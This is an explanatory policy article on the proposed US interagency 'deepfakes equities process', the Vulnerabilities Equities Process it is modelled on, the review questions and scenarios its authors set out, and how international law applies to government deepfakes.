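# The "deepfakes equities process": interagency review before a government uses a deepfake

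## What was proposed in 2023, and why

The deepfakes equities process is a proposed procedure in which several United States departments and agencies would together weigh the possible benefits and harms of a deepfake before the government used it. A deepfake is audio, video, an image or text made with AI to show a person saying or doing something they did not, or an event that did not happen as shown. In Washington, an agency's "equity" is its stake in a decision, such as intelligence value, a legal duty or public trust.

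Byman, Gao and colleagues proposed the idea in *Deepfakes and International Conflict*, a policy brief published in January 2023 by the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole work on security policy. Chongyang Gao and V.S. Subrahmanian are computer scientists at Northwestern University who had built their own deepfake system. The brief opens with a case from the war in Ukraine, which was then less than a year old.

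### The surrender video

On 2 March 2022, six days into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's Center for Strategic Communications warned on Facebook that Ukrainians might soon see President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announce a surrender on television, in footage made with machine learning. The fact-checking site Mimikama quotes the warning, in which the center said such a fake would be meant to spread panic and trick Ukrainian troops into giving up.

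The fake came two weeks later. On 16 March hackers broke into a broadcast of the television channel Ukraine 24 and ran a message in Zelenskyy's name along the bottom of the screen, telling people to stop fighting and hand over their weapons. The same day a video of Zelenskyy saying much the same thing turned up on Ukrainian websites. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), the work of a digital forensics group at the Atlantic Council, a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel posted a copy only two hours after the file's creation, and the message then spread on VKontakte, a Russian social network. (Byman and colleagues date the video itself to 2 March, which was the day of the warning.)

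The denials were about as quick. Ukraine 24 announced that the message was fake and added that "we have repeatedly warned about this", as translated in Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022). Zelenskyy filmed a short reply and called the messages a childish provocation. Ukrainians mocked the deepfake's picture and sound.

Byman and colleagues call the Zelenskyy surrender deepfake the first high-profile use of a deepfake during an armed conflict, and a turning point. It is poor evidence that deepfakes work, because it failed, and nearly everything favoured the defence. The fake was crude, the audience knew what to expect, and the president was free to answer. Fortune (2022) quoted John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, which studies disinformation and malware, as saying, "The deepfake wasn't convincing, and he could reply fast". A commander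 who had lost contact with the troops could not have replied so quickly. Even Zelenskyy's denial did not persuade everyone. DFRLab noted that some commenters in Russia supposed he had posted the surrender himself in desperation and then changed his mind.

### What it took to make one

The "deep" in "deepfake" comes from deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks on data. In 2023 the typical method for video was the generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two programs train against each other. A generator produces an image, at first little more than noise, and a discriminator tries to tell it apart from real ones. The generator uses the discriminator's results to make a better fake, and the cycle repeats until neither program improves.

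Gao, Subrahmanian and an undergraduate, Alex Feng, used open-source GAN code to build a system called TREAD (Terrorism Reduction with Artificial Intelligence Deepfakes). The Northwestern Buffett Institute describes it as a project on what deepfakes mean for conflict and counter-terrorism. The team's demonstration shows Abu Mohammad al-Adnani, a dead member of the Islamic State, saying what the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad had said in a real video.

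TREAD needed 15 to 20 minutes of video of a "trainer" (the person whose words the target would appear to speak), a good headshot of the target and a recording of the target's voice. The operator had to train the model only once for each pair of trainer and target, which took several hours. After that, the trainer could record anything in any language, for a few seconds or for hours, and the model would return a video of the target saying it. Byman and colleagues estimated that the hardware might cost no more than $10,000 and concluded that the intelligence service of virtually any country could do this with little difficulty.

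Those figures were out of date by June 2026. *Real-Time Generation of Streamable Talking Portrait Video with Reference-Guided Deep Compression VAEs* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates realistic talking video from one photograph and a recording of speech. It runs in real time on a single graphics processor and needs no separate training for the person shown. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes openly released models that clone a voice from three seconds of audio. These advances strengthen the first premise of the 2023 brief. If almost anyone can make a convincing fake, technical difficulty will not stop a government from making one, and any restraint has to come from how it decides whether to use one.

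The four authors also did not expect detection software to solve the problem. Someone who wants to beat a new detector can use it as the discriminator and retrain the generator until its fakes get through. They expected this back-and-forth to eventually make detection infeasible or too slow to matter. They therefore advised defending against deepfakes by authenticating genuine material, for instance with separate verification codes for military orders, and by warning audiences in advance, as Ukraine had done.

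### Why a democracy would want a procedure

Byman and colleagues list eight things a deepfake could do in a conflict. It could give a false order, as the surrender video did, and a fake commander could also tell soldiers to retreat or leave a strong position. It could divide an army by showing its leaders laughing at the dead or calling the war lost. It could supply a pretext for war, as SS officers did in 1939 when they put on Polish uniforms, seized a radio station and broadcast a message condemning Germany. It could also cause confusion, because soldiers may ignore a real order once they have heard that their leaders' orders could be fake.

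The 2023 proposal acknowledges that deepfakes will often fail and that influence operations have always had mixed results. But a forgery can do damage even after the victim denounces it. During the Cold War, American intelligence sent letters in the name of East Germany's trade ministry, telling the ministry's customers that it could no longer take orders. The East Germans denounced the letters as forgeries, but still had to write to all their customers because they did not know which of them had received one.

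Democracies will be tempted to run such operations too. The brief gives two hypothetical examples, a fake Russian general ordering troops away from a besieged Ukrainian city so that relief can get in, and a fake terrorist leader attacking rivals to split the movement. It supports the claim that a democratic government would go ahead with an analogy. The United States reportedly used a vaccination drive as cover in the hunt for Osama bin Laden, and a government that accepts that kind of risk may accept this one. This does not show that any democracy had used a deepfake. Subrahmanian later gave a more ordinary reason to expect it in *How Should Governments Use Deepfakes?*, a podcast discussion with Lostri, Byman and colleagues (2024). Officials with a mission to complete in 24 or 48 hours will use whatever tools are available, and Subrahmanian fears they will not think through the wider consequences.

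The argument centres on the wider consequences. Byman and colleagues argue that democracies have more to lose from unreliable information, because their citizens are used to better information and their political systems depend on an informed public. If a government mishandles one manipulated story, people may stop believing what it says about hundreds of others. They assert this asymmetry more than they demonstrate it. They also cite work by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace on how authoritarian regimes can be misled by their own bad information, which suggests that autocracies are vulnerable too. The two points are compatible, since a dictatorship may be easy to deceive with a fake even if the democracy that sends it loses much of its own public's trust.

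One of those harms is the liar's dividend, a term the brief takes from Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron for the advantage that deepfakes give to people who dismiss genuine evidence against them as fake. Because people know deepfakes exist, a politician filmed taking a bribe can say that the recording is AI-generated, and this excuse becomes more believable as the public learns how good the technology is.

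Doubt about whether a video is real can also do harm, even if nobody proves it is fake. A video of Gabon's president giving a stilted, expressionless address may have been a deepfake, or it may have shown a sick man. Critics questioned his fitness to rule, and the military attempted a coup.

A government caught using deepfakes adds to the liar's dividend. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024), in *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, point out that the adversary can then dismiss any damaging information, true or not, as an American fabrication. This harm depends on exposure, which is in some tension with the earlier forecast that detection will fail in the long run. If nobody can spot the fakes, perhaps nobody will catch the government. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian are more hopeful in the 2024 article, where they expect detection to keep improving. A deepfake can also be exposed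 without detection software. On the podcast with Lostri and colleagues, Byman observed that even successful operations often leak later, sometimes because someone wants credit or a bigger budget for having fooled a foreign leader.

Byman and colleagues propose a fairly strict rule for propaganda and a looser one for everything else. They say democratic officials should not answer an enemy's deepfake propaganda in kind, and should in particular avoid using deepfakes to divide allies, undermine popular support or polarise societies. For intelligence operations, they say only that governments should be wary. The benefits of some narrowly targeted deepfakes might outweigh the harms, they argue, and since governments will "almost certainly" consider making them, there should be oversight and a consistent way to decide.

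A supporter of a flat ban would object at this step, because the temptation officials will face is a reason for some rule, and a ban is also a rule. The brief's case for review instead of a ban depends on the judgement that a few deepfakes may deserve approval, which it supports with only imagined examples.

### What the authors asked for

The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs. In the introduction, the four authors write that the US government "should establish" a Deepfakes Equities Process. The wording is weaker in the summary and the closing recommendation, where they write "consider establishing". The summary also refers to "something like" such a process, "loosely modeled" on those for cybersecurity. The model is the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), the interagency procedure the US government uses to decide whether to disclose a newly found software flaw or keep it secret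 for use.

The proposed process would decide when the benefits of using a deepfake against a high-profile target outweigh the risks. The brief does not ask for a review of every piece of synthetic media that an agency might produce. Several agencies would be involved because a deepfake of this kind affects many parts of government besides the one that wants to use it, and each should be able to offer input "as needed and as appropriate". The brief does not specify who would run the review, which agencies would sit on it or what would happen if they disagreed. Its wording allows for either an advisory body or one with the power to refuse.

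Alongside the process, they suggest an international code of conduct on governments' use of deepfakes. The code would set limits shared by several states, whereas the equities process would be one government's way of judging its own plans case by case. The summary presents the code as a project for the United States and its democratic allies. The main text also raises the possibility of a United Nations agreement, which would need support from much less friendly governments. The authors concede that states already using deepfakes might be unenthusiastic, but think even these states might accept limits on fakes that could disrupt industry or health care.

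Their precedent for a deepfake code is the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, which they call "flawed and imperfect". It has procedures for exchanging information between countries in criminal investigations. A deepfake code would require a much greater sacrifice, since each state would have to give up one of its own intelligence tools, not just help a neighbour catch criminals. The likelihood of a code also affects how much a government would want to keep deepfakes available. Subrahmanian told Lostri and colleagues that unless all adversaries agree not to use deepfakes, it may be sensible to hold them in reserve, for use with great caution.

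Byman, Gao and their two co-authors returned to the idea on the website Lawfare in May 2023. *The Case for a Deepfake Equities Process* extended the review to any US government entity that wanted to use a deepfake. Byman and Subrahmanian then developed the idea further with Daniel Linna, who teaches law at Northwestern. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) published their report, *Government Use of Deepfakes*, in March 2024. That May, in a second Lawfare article, Byman and colleagues argued for a group run by the White House.

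The wider scope of May 2023 removes the need to settle who decides whether a target is prominent enough to require a review. It also covers many deepfakes that the January brief left out. The same Lawfare article gives the hypothetical example of a government releasing obviously absurd deepfakes to teach the public how easily images can be manipulated. Under the wider rule, an agency would have to submit those for review too.

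## The model: how the US decides what to do with secret software flaws

When a government finds a software flaw that nobody else knows about, it can tell the software's maker, which can then fix it for everyone, or it can keep the flaw secret and use it to break into other people's computers. Such a flaw is called a zero-day because the maker has had no time to fix it. If the government reports the flaw, it loses a way to spy on its enemies, but keeping it secret leaves its own citizens running faulty software, and a criminal or foreign spy may find the same flaw.

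US agencies decide among themselves what to do with secret software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Its rules are in the U.S. Government's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually known as the charter. Agencies should disclose a flaw unless there is an "overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes.

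### From discovery to decision

A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means the government found it after 16 February 2010, when the first version of the policy took effect. A flaw is publicly known if the software's maker knows about it or if anyone can read about it, such as in a trade journal.

The agency that found the flaw sends a description, the names of the affected products and a recommendation (disclose or keep secret) to an executive secretariat. The National Security Agency (NSA) serves as the secretariat, which creates a possible conflict of interest because the NSA also breaks into foreign systems. The charter requires the secretariat to stay neutral, and the National Security Council (NSC) official who directs the process may give the work to another agency.

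The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies. Any agency with a stake claims an equity and has five business days to say whether it agrees with the recommendation. If it disagrees, experts from the submitting agency have seven business days to try to reach agreement with it. The case then goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly. The board ratifies any agreement the agencies have reached. If its members cannot reach consensus, they vote. Byman and colleagues describe this as a majority vote, though the charter does not specify a margin.

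The board has ten members: the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the CIA, and the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. Justice's membership includes the FBI, and Defense's includes the NSA and Cyber Command. Other agencies can take part when they have a stake in a particular flaw.

An agency that claimed an equity has five business days to contest the decision. If it does, the dispute moves up through the NSC. The government does not disclose the flaw until the dispute is over, so an agency that wants to keep it secret can delay disclosure by appealing.

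Once the decision to disclose is final, the submitting agency tells the maker about the flaw, within seven business days where possible, and checks that the maker acts on it. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it must review the case every year until someone discloses or fixes the flaw. If an agency sees an attacker using a flaw that the board has kept secret, the discussion reopens by the next business day. Short of full disclosure, the government can also limit how its agencies use a flaw, warn allies in secret, or circulate advice on protection without revealing the flaw.

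Annex B of the charter lists the questions the agencies should consider. Most concern defence: how widely people use the product, how likely an adversary is to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and how many users would install a fix. The last one matters because attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs, then attack users who have not installed it. Other questions concern the flaw's value for spying or police work, and whether there is another way to get the same result. Two more concern the damage to relations with industry and with other countries if it came out that the government knew about the flaw.

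The public text gives no weights for these questions. Katie Moussouris, a former security strategist at Microsoft, doubts that a reliable formula exists. Moussouris told the journalist Kim Zetter, in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, that even software makers struggle to judge the risk because they cannot tell how many medical devices or banking machines contain their code.

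### A flaw in Microsoft Word

Byman and colleagues explain the process with a hypothetical case. The FBI finds a flaw in Microsoft Word and reports it to the secretariat. The NSA would like to use the flaw to hack an Iranian drone development site whose staff use Microsoft Office. But the Pentagon may use Office widely too. If the Iranians notice the break-in, they learn about the flaw, and they or their allies could use it against the Pentagon. The board might therefore give up the operation and tell Microsoft about the flaw.

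If the target were instead the internal network of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and there were intelligence about imminent attacks, the board might keep the flaw and use it. The risk to the Pentagon would be the same as before, but the operation would be worth more.

The example also shows a weakness in the board's design. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so one board member represents both sides of this argument. The department could settle the disagreement internally and present only one view to the other nine members.

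### What is known of its record

The government has used software flaws offensively since at least the 1990s, but had no interagency process for weighing them until 2010, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. It then kept the new process secret for four years. In 2014 Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had long known about Heartbleed, a serious hole in software that websites use to encrypt traffic. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and, to support the denial, revealed a formal process that favoured disclosure.

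That interagency process had a written charter but had barely been running. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zetter that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and that it reviewed only its own and didn't bring them to the NSC.

The government released that first charter in 2016, in response to a lawsuit. The same year, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools. Schneier (2016) took the leak as proof that the agency was stockpiling flaws despite official assurances, in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*. The revised charter followed in November 2017, and Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017) welcomed it as a break with blanket secrecy in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*.

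By then the danger of keeping a flaw secret had become obvious. The government had decided through the VEP to keep a flaw in Microsoft's software secret, according to *It's Time to Reform the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities*, and attackers later exploited it in WannaCry and NotPetya, two cyberattacks that spread worldwide in 2017. IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now* quotes Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who had worked for the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ, as calling the VEP "thin public relations cover".

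Some flaws can also skip the review. The charter allows agencies to leave out flaws that are covered by agreements with partners or connected with sensitive operations, and the details are in a classified annex. Agencies buy some flaws from private sellers, and Zetter notes that those bought under a non-disclosure agreement are exempt. Agencies must still report the flaws they leave out to the board's chair. The other members learn how many flaws each agency has left out but do not get to debate them.

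The process is policy, not law, so a president can change it. Congress has passed laws only on reporting. Title 50 of the U.S. Code requires a yearly classified report to the intelligence committees on how many flaws agencies submitted for review, how many they excluded from it and how many they disclosed. The public is entitled only to the number disclosed and the number of those that the software's makers are known to have fixed.

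The first such figures came out around the start of 2025. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023, 29 of them newly submitted and 10 reconsidered from earlier years. The appendix doesn't give the number of flaws the board kept secret, and the number fixed is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. No figures for later years seem to be public.

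Outsiders still cannot tell how strongly the process favours disclosure. In 2015 the NSA put its disclosure rate at more than 91 percent, but a former White House official quoted by Lincoln Daily News thought it reasonable to assume that the agency had already used many of those flaws for spying. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, estimated from interviews and budgets that the NSA's stock of undisclosed flaws was in the dozens, far below what an audience of hackers had guessed (Fortune, 2016). The 39 disclosures could have come from a small stock or a large one. The ten reconsiderations are evidence that the yearly reassessment sometimes changes a decision, although nobody outside the government knows how long it had held those flaws.

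### More flaws, found faster

AI has put the process under new pressure in 2026. Melissa Hathaway describes models that can find exploitable flaws on their own, at a speed and scale not seen before (abstract posted in Schneier 2026, *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*). *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel 2026) argues that this flood of flaws demands changes to how the US decides which ones to keep secret. The review board meets once a month and considers flaws case by case, so a flood of them would be hard to handle.

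AI also affects the answer to one of the questions in Annex B, how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. The argument for secrecy weakens as that likelihood rises. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, considers the effect on the agencies, which may have fewer usable flaws left once AI has helped others find them.

The government's main response has bypassed the VEP. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed in June, set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes, but does not mention the VEP. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that the clearinghouse opened in July under the name Gold Eagle. The flaws it finds may never reach the Equities Review Board,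 because the VEP's charter exempts flaws that security researchers find and intend to disclose quickly. Congress may involve the VEP more directly. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill reported in May, has a section on reviewing AI security vulnerabilities under the process.

A deepfake review could run into the same trouble with volume, at least under the wider scope of May 2023.

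### How a deepfake differs from a flaw

The charter's case for sometimes keeping a flaw secret rests partly on the fact that the government "has not created these vulnerabilities". They would exist even if the NSA had never looked for them. A government deepfake exists only because someone in the government made it, a difference Byman and colleagues acknowledge. Doing nothing about a software flaw is unsafe because the faulty software is already in use. If a board rejects a deepfake, the government loses whatever the operation would have achieved, but no new danger results. This is a reason to make refusal the default and to require the agency that wants to go ahead to justify the deepfake.

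Another difference is that nearly all of the useful deliberation about a deepfake has to happen before release, because the government cannot recall it afterward. Copies spread, and people who believed it may never see the correction. The board, by contrast, can keep a flaw secret at first and disclose it in a later year, as it did with the ten flaws it reconsidered in fiscal 2023. Waiting still carries a risk, since somebody else may find and use the flaw before the board changes its mind.

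A deepfake review would also have to give more weight to relations with companies than the VEP does. Microsoft would be glad to learn of a flaw in Word, but a social media company that unknowingly hosted a government deepfake would have been used without its consent, and would probably take the video down if it found out. Byman and colleagues expect that companies treated this way would be less willing to work with the government afterwards. Annex B of the VEP includes a question about relations with industry, but it is one of more than twenty.

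The paper also argues that the potential for retaliation is far greater with deepfakes than with software flaws, because individuals and armed groups can make deepfakes as well as states can. This is right about who could retaliate, but it is less clear that an American deepfake would add much to the danger, since all these people can already make their own. A software flaw is riskier in one respect, because the Iranians in the Word example gain a new weapon when they discover the break-in. Exposing a deepfake would mainly give them an excuse to retaliate and give others a reason to distrust the United States.

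That distrust is the harm the VEP gives the least guidance on. Annex B has no question about how an operation would affect the public's ability to believe what it sees. Byman and colleagues want a deepfake review to consider domestic effects even when the target is abroad, but they do not explain how to measure them.

Their May 2023 article also leaves out much of the VEP's procedure. It includes no deadlines, no secretariat to circulate cases and keep records, no annual report and no later reassessment. It proposes only a formal process that works "in a timely way" and ends in consensus or high-level approval. (The 2024 report would put a White House-run commission in charge.) A short article need not settle such details, but the VEP's deadlines would be hard to borrow. If the agencies disagree about a flaw and use all the time they have, 13 business days can pass before the case reaches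 the board, while Subrahmanian was worried about officials with 24 or 48 hours to complete a mission.

The VEP's record-keeping would be easier to adapt to deepfakes. In a yearly reassessment, reviewers could not undo a deepfake already released, but they could compare the harm that agencies predicted with what happened, and withdraw approval for fakes not yet released. An annual report would show Congress how often agencies asked to use deepfakes and how often they got approval. Without one, agencies could ignore a deepfake review, as they ignored the early VEP for three years before the public knew it existed.

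The VEP's reason for having a board is the part that applies best to deepfakes. The charter places the process outside any single agency because the agencies' missions compete, and they compete over deepfakes too. The military officers who want to broadcast a fake general are poorly placed to judge how it would harm the diplomats, or the officials who must later persuade the public that a real video is real. Those people should be heard before the fake is released. The VEP's public record does not yet show whether hearing them changes many decisions. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the 2023 figures, told Zetter that the public still does not know how often the agencies that want to use a flaw outvote the ones that want it fixed.

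## How a deepfake review would run, from request to decision

The May 2023 article left open who would run a deepfake review and who would make the final decision. In their CSIS report of March 2024, Byman and colleagues proposed that a deepfake equities commission carry out the review and that the president give final approval. The White House would run the commission, and a senior director of the National Security Council would chair it.

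### From the agency to the president

An agency that wanted to use a deepfake would first write up its case. In the CSIS report's example, the Defense Department wants to discredit a foreign military official. It would have to describe the deepfake and its expected effect on the adversary's forces. It would also have to consider how the deepfake might mislead people in the United States and allied countries, and what would happen if someone exposed the operation.

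The commission would have one member each from the departments of Defense, Justice, State and the Treasury, and one from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They would discuss whether the fake was legal, how it might affect diplomacy, and whether a more conventional operation could do the same job. Another member would represent the American public and judge how much damage the fake would do if it entered domestic debate. Under the proposal, this member might have to be someone from civil society with a security clearance.

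The commission would start from the presumption that the government should not use deepfakes. If it recommended using one, the president would have to approve it, because deepfakes are new and the first decisions would set precedents. Byman and colleagues suggest that the government might later approve certain categories in advance if deepfakes became common, and that the president might delegate approval to the secretary of defense or another senior official during an ongoing conflict.

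That delegation could be a large exception. In a war, most requests would probably come from the Defense Department, and its own head could then approve them, which an interagency review is meant to prevent.

The 2024 report sets no voting rule, deadlines or right of appeal for the commission. In their May 2024 article, Byman and colleagues write that the group itself would decide whether to go ahead, and do not mention the president's approval. The two versions are compatible if the commission can refuse a deepfake on its own but needs the president's signature to approve one. That would suit a presumption against use, but neither the report nor the article states this arrangement explicitly.

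It is also unclear whether the commission would review every deepfake. A former White House lawyer told the authors that if the president had already approved a covert action finding (the written authorisation US law requires for such action), "the CIA alone would decide" whether to use deepfakes. The authors don't say whether their commission would change that.

The membership also changed from the May 2023 article, in which Byman and colleagues wanted the Commerce Department to consider how social media companies would react and thought the review might need pollsters with security clearances to estimate the public's response. The 2024 commission has neither, but it adds the State Department, which the earlier article did not mention. Leaving out Commerce is a real loss, given their concern about keeping the companies' cooperation. The pollsters would have found it difficult to estimate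 the public's response, because they could hardly ask people about a secret deepfake.

### Five scenarios and six interviews

Byman and colleagues wrote five hypothetical scenarios and discussed them with six senior figures to work out what the commission should ask. The six were a retired US general, a retired head of a US intelligence agency, a retired general from Asia, a former White House and NSC lawyer, a technology executive and a disinformation specialist at a European think tank.

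Three of the scenarios concern foreign governments. In one, intelligence agencies want to bring down a hostile ruler after a disputed election, using fakes that show him taking a payoff and laughing at dead protesters. In another, they want to help a country's intelligence chief overthrow its leader before the leader can commit genocide. The third involves a country about to invade its neighbour. The other two are commercial. In one, a government releases a deepfake to calm a stock market that hackers have crashed with another fake. In the other, a drug company fills its network with flawed designs for thieves to steal.

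Six people are too few to show what officials in general think, and the "some" who are reported to have accepted an idea may be only two people. The six include no career diplomat. They also include no journalist or human rights investigator, who might later have to convince the public that footage of a real atrocity is genuine.

None of the scenarios covers a deepfake used against an enemy the sender is already at war with. John Tramazzo, a US Army lawyer, defended that use in a 2023 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He agrees that the decision needs careful deliberation, but he distinguishes between use in war and use short of war, which the commission would not. He argues that deepfakes could help deceive enemy forces in an armed conflict, but that short of war the damage to American credibility outweighs any benefit.

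The six agreed that governments should use deepfakes only in restricted settings, with proper authorisation, and never to influence their own population. They also rejected the stock market plan, because the government would be lying to the public to help a private company.

The drug company's decoys came closest to unanimous approval, with only one interviewee unenthusiastic. In a harsher version, a thief steals 100 missile designs, 99 of them fake, and builds the wrong one, which explodes and kills six workers. Again, all but one interviewee blamed the thief. But Subrahmanian confirmed to Lostri and colleagues that a company protecting its own files would not have to go to the commission, so the interviewees' favorite use is little help in deciding what the commission should approve.

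They disagreed more about retaliation. A corporate leader favoured never using deepfakes first, but was willing to answer an enemy's fakes with a flood of them. A military leader from outside the United States also thought retaliation might be acceptable. The former White House lawyer preferred to expose the enemy's fakes quickly and use cyber operations to stop them spreading. Byman and colleagues worry that a flood of retaliatory fakes would make the internet worse for billions of ordinary users. The only retaliation they discuss in their May 2024 article uses clearly labelled deepfakes.

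Fakes that depict real atrocities were another difficult case. Some interviewees would accept a fake image of a burial pit if there was strong evidence of the killings but no photograph because taking one could be fatal. Byman told Lostri and colleagues that such an image could help people understand events, as good fiction does. But if people learned that the image was fake, they might conclude that the killings were too, and distrust local people who had risked their lives to film actual killings. Byman therefore saw advantages in labeling the image as fake, although copies can easily lose the label.

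According to Subrahmanian, one of the six opposed deepfakes under almost any circumstances. The CSIS report does not set out that person's argument separately, even though a flat ban is the main alternative to the commission.

### The seven questions, applied to an invasion

Byman and colleagues drew seven questions from the interviews, covering efficacy, audience, harms, law, target, goal and traceability. The invasion scenario shows how a review would apply them.

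Country R is preparing to invade a small neighbour. Western intelligence learns that R is making deepfakes in which the neighbour's troops fire first. A Western government considers releasing its own deepfake, in which R's leader boasts about making fake videos and how easily he fools his people. It hopes to make the leader less popular and to discredit R's fakes before they appear. The Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare* discusses a close parallel, an alleged Russian plan to use a deepfake as evidence of Ukrainian "genocide" against Russian speakers.

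Efficacy covers both whether the fake would work and whether an honest method might work equally well. R's leader could deny the boast at once and rally the country against a foreign plot. As an honest alternative, the government could publish its evidence that R is making fakes, at some risk to its sources. The May 2023 article describes a hypothetical case in which officials raise another objection to a similar fake of Vladimir Putin, that it would have more impact after the war had begun.

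The audience would be enormous, because the video has to reach R's public to do any good and could spread from there to anyone. "You can't control it," a retired US officer told the authors. The former White House lawyer advised against any deepfake that would attract "lots of eyeballs". Making the video in R's language would do little to protect Americans from it, because subtitles and automatic translation are easy to add.

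Possible harms include a frightened leader invading sooner or cracking down on people who protested after seeing the video. Lostri doubted that anyone could blame such events on one fake. Linna replied that asking about harms at least makes officials think about who might get hurt, and that a good process would learn from whatever they missed. Someone would have to check for those missed harms afterward, but the CSIS report does not assign anyone to do so.

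The target is a head of state, which calls for the strictest scrutiny. One US military leader thought presidents would be very reluctant to approve such a fake because they worry about precedent, while their subordinates concentrate on the objective. Byman and colleagues add that it matters whether the person shown is alive. The dead cannot deny a video or lose power because of it, though the video may still hurt people close to them.

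The best argument for the request is that the video might help prevent a war. But one of the proposed review questions is whether a deepfake would protect the nation's own citizens from immediate harm, and here the people in danger are the neighbour's citizens. R has not yet released its fakes, so the video would not be retaliation, and a policy of no first use would rule it out.

Traceability covers both the chance that someone traces the fake to its maker and the damage if they do. The damage would be unusually bad here, because R's leader could show that a Western government had invented his confession to making fakes, then use that to dismiss real evidence against him (the "liar's dividend"). Even if nobody could prove the confession was invented at the time, someone might be able to a year or two later with better detection tools.

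Byman and colleagues do not weight the questions or say whether to approve the video, though they say it may not make sense if R is likely to retaliate with force or its own deepfakes. The answers point towards refusal, because only the goal clearly favours the video, and the government might achieve that goal by publishing the truth.

A fake meant for one person is a harder case. In the CSIS report's example, an agency arranges for Putin alone to see a video of Sergey Naryshkin, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, and General Valery Gerasimov discussing something treasonous. If the plan works, the public never sees the video. Byman pointed out on the podcast that Putin would have reason to keep it quiet, because he would not want people to know that his generals were disloyal. Asking the two men would not settle the matter, since they would deny it either way.

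The agency would need precise intelligence and a believable way to get the video to Putin. If he believed it, he might purge his officers or speed up an invasion, and his decision could affect millions of people who never saw the video. The small audience reduces the danger to public trust, at least until someone leaks the story, but it doesn't reduce the danger of a violent reaction.

### What international law rules out

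The clearest legal rule, Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, applies only during war. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. A side commits perfidy when it leads an enemy to rely on a protection in the laws of war, such as the one for soldiers who surrender, and then betrays that trust. Ruses, such as decoys and false information about troop movements, are legal because they do not abuse those protections.

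Eric Talbot Jensen and Summer Crockett apply the distinction between perfidy and ruses to deepfakes in the Lieber Institute's *"Deepfakes" and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020). In their example, a commander receives a deepfake of his chief of defence staff announcing that the enemy is surrendering and ordering him to stand down. Enemy troops approach unopposed and then attack. This is perfidy, because the troops get close by exploiting the commander's duty to accept a surrender. A fake order that sent his supplies to the wrong place would be a ruse.

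The rule protects people who genuinely surrender as well as the people deceived. Soldiers who cannot trust signals of surrender have less reason to hold their fire when a surrender is real, as Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei point out in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026). The United States is not a party to the Protocol and disputes part of the rule, including whether it covers captures.

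The line between a lawful ruse and perfidy can be hard to draw. Akkuş (2025), in *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, suggests that faking a commander's order could be perfidy if the troops who obeyed it were captured or killed as a result. This is hard to reconcile with Article 37, because soldiers who follow an order from their own side are not relying on a legal protection. A ruse that is not perfidy can still violate the duty to take constant care to spare civilians. In Jensen and Crockett's example, civilians who hear of the surrender leave their shelters just before the attack.

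In the invasion scenario, the government making the deepfake is not at war with R, so vaguer principles apply. The principle of sovereignty bars a state from interfering with another government's essential functions, such as elections and national security. The principle of non-intervention bars it from coercing another state on matters that state is free to decide, such as its political system.

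Byman and colleagues think the fake boast would probably count as propaganda and violate neither principle. Their answer might change if the government meant to coerce R. An agency could therefore weaken its legal case by promising that the video would force R to change course, which looks more like coercion than merely embarrassing its leader. The agency could reply that R has no right to invade anyone, or that the video is a countermeasure (a normally illegal act that the law permits in response to another state's violation). But experts disagree about whether a third country can take countermeasures on the victim's behalf.

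In *Disinformation in cyberspace*, Pijpers (2025) takes a stricter view of sovereignty. He examines Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that spread false stories through copies of Western news sites. He concludes that the campaign violated the sovereignty of countries such as France and Germany by interfering with their political independence, but doubts that it was coercive, because their citizens could still make up their own minds. By that standard, a Western deepfake about a foreign election could also be illegal, although Byman and colleagues thought the fakes in their election scenario might be lawful.

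Governments still disagree about whether sovereignty is a separate binding rule in cyberspace. According to Pijpers, Britain does not accept that it is, while France, the Netherlands, the European Union and the African Union do. The United States and Israel have avoided a clear position. Gooden, in *Disinformation and Deepfakes in Conflict*, counts 42 states that have published views on international law and cyber operations, but only seven of them directly address disinformation. A United Nations working group finished five years of talks in July 2025 without agreeing on how the law applies.

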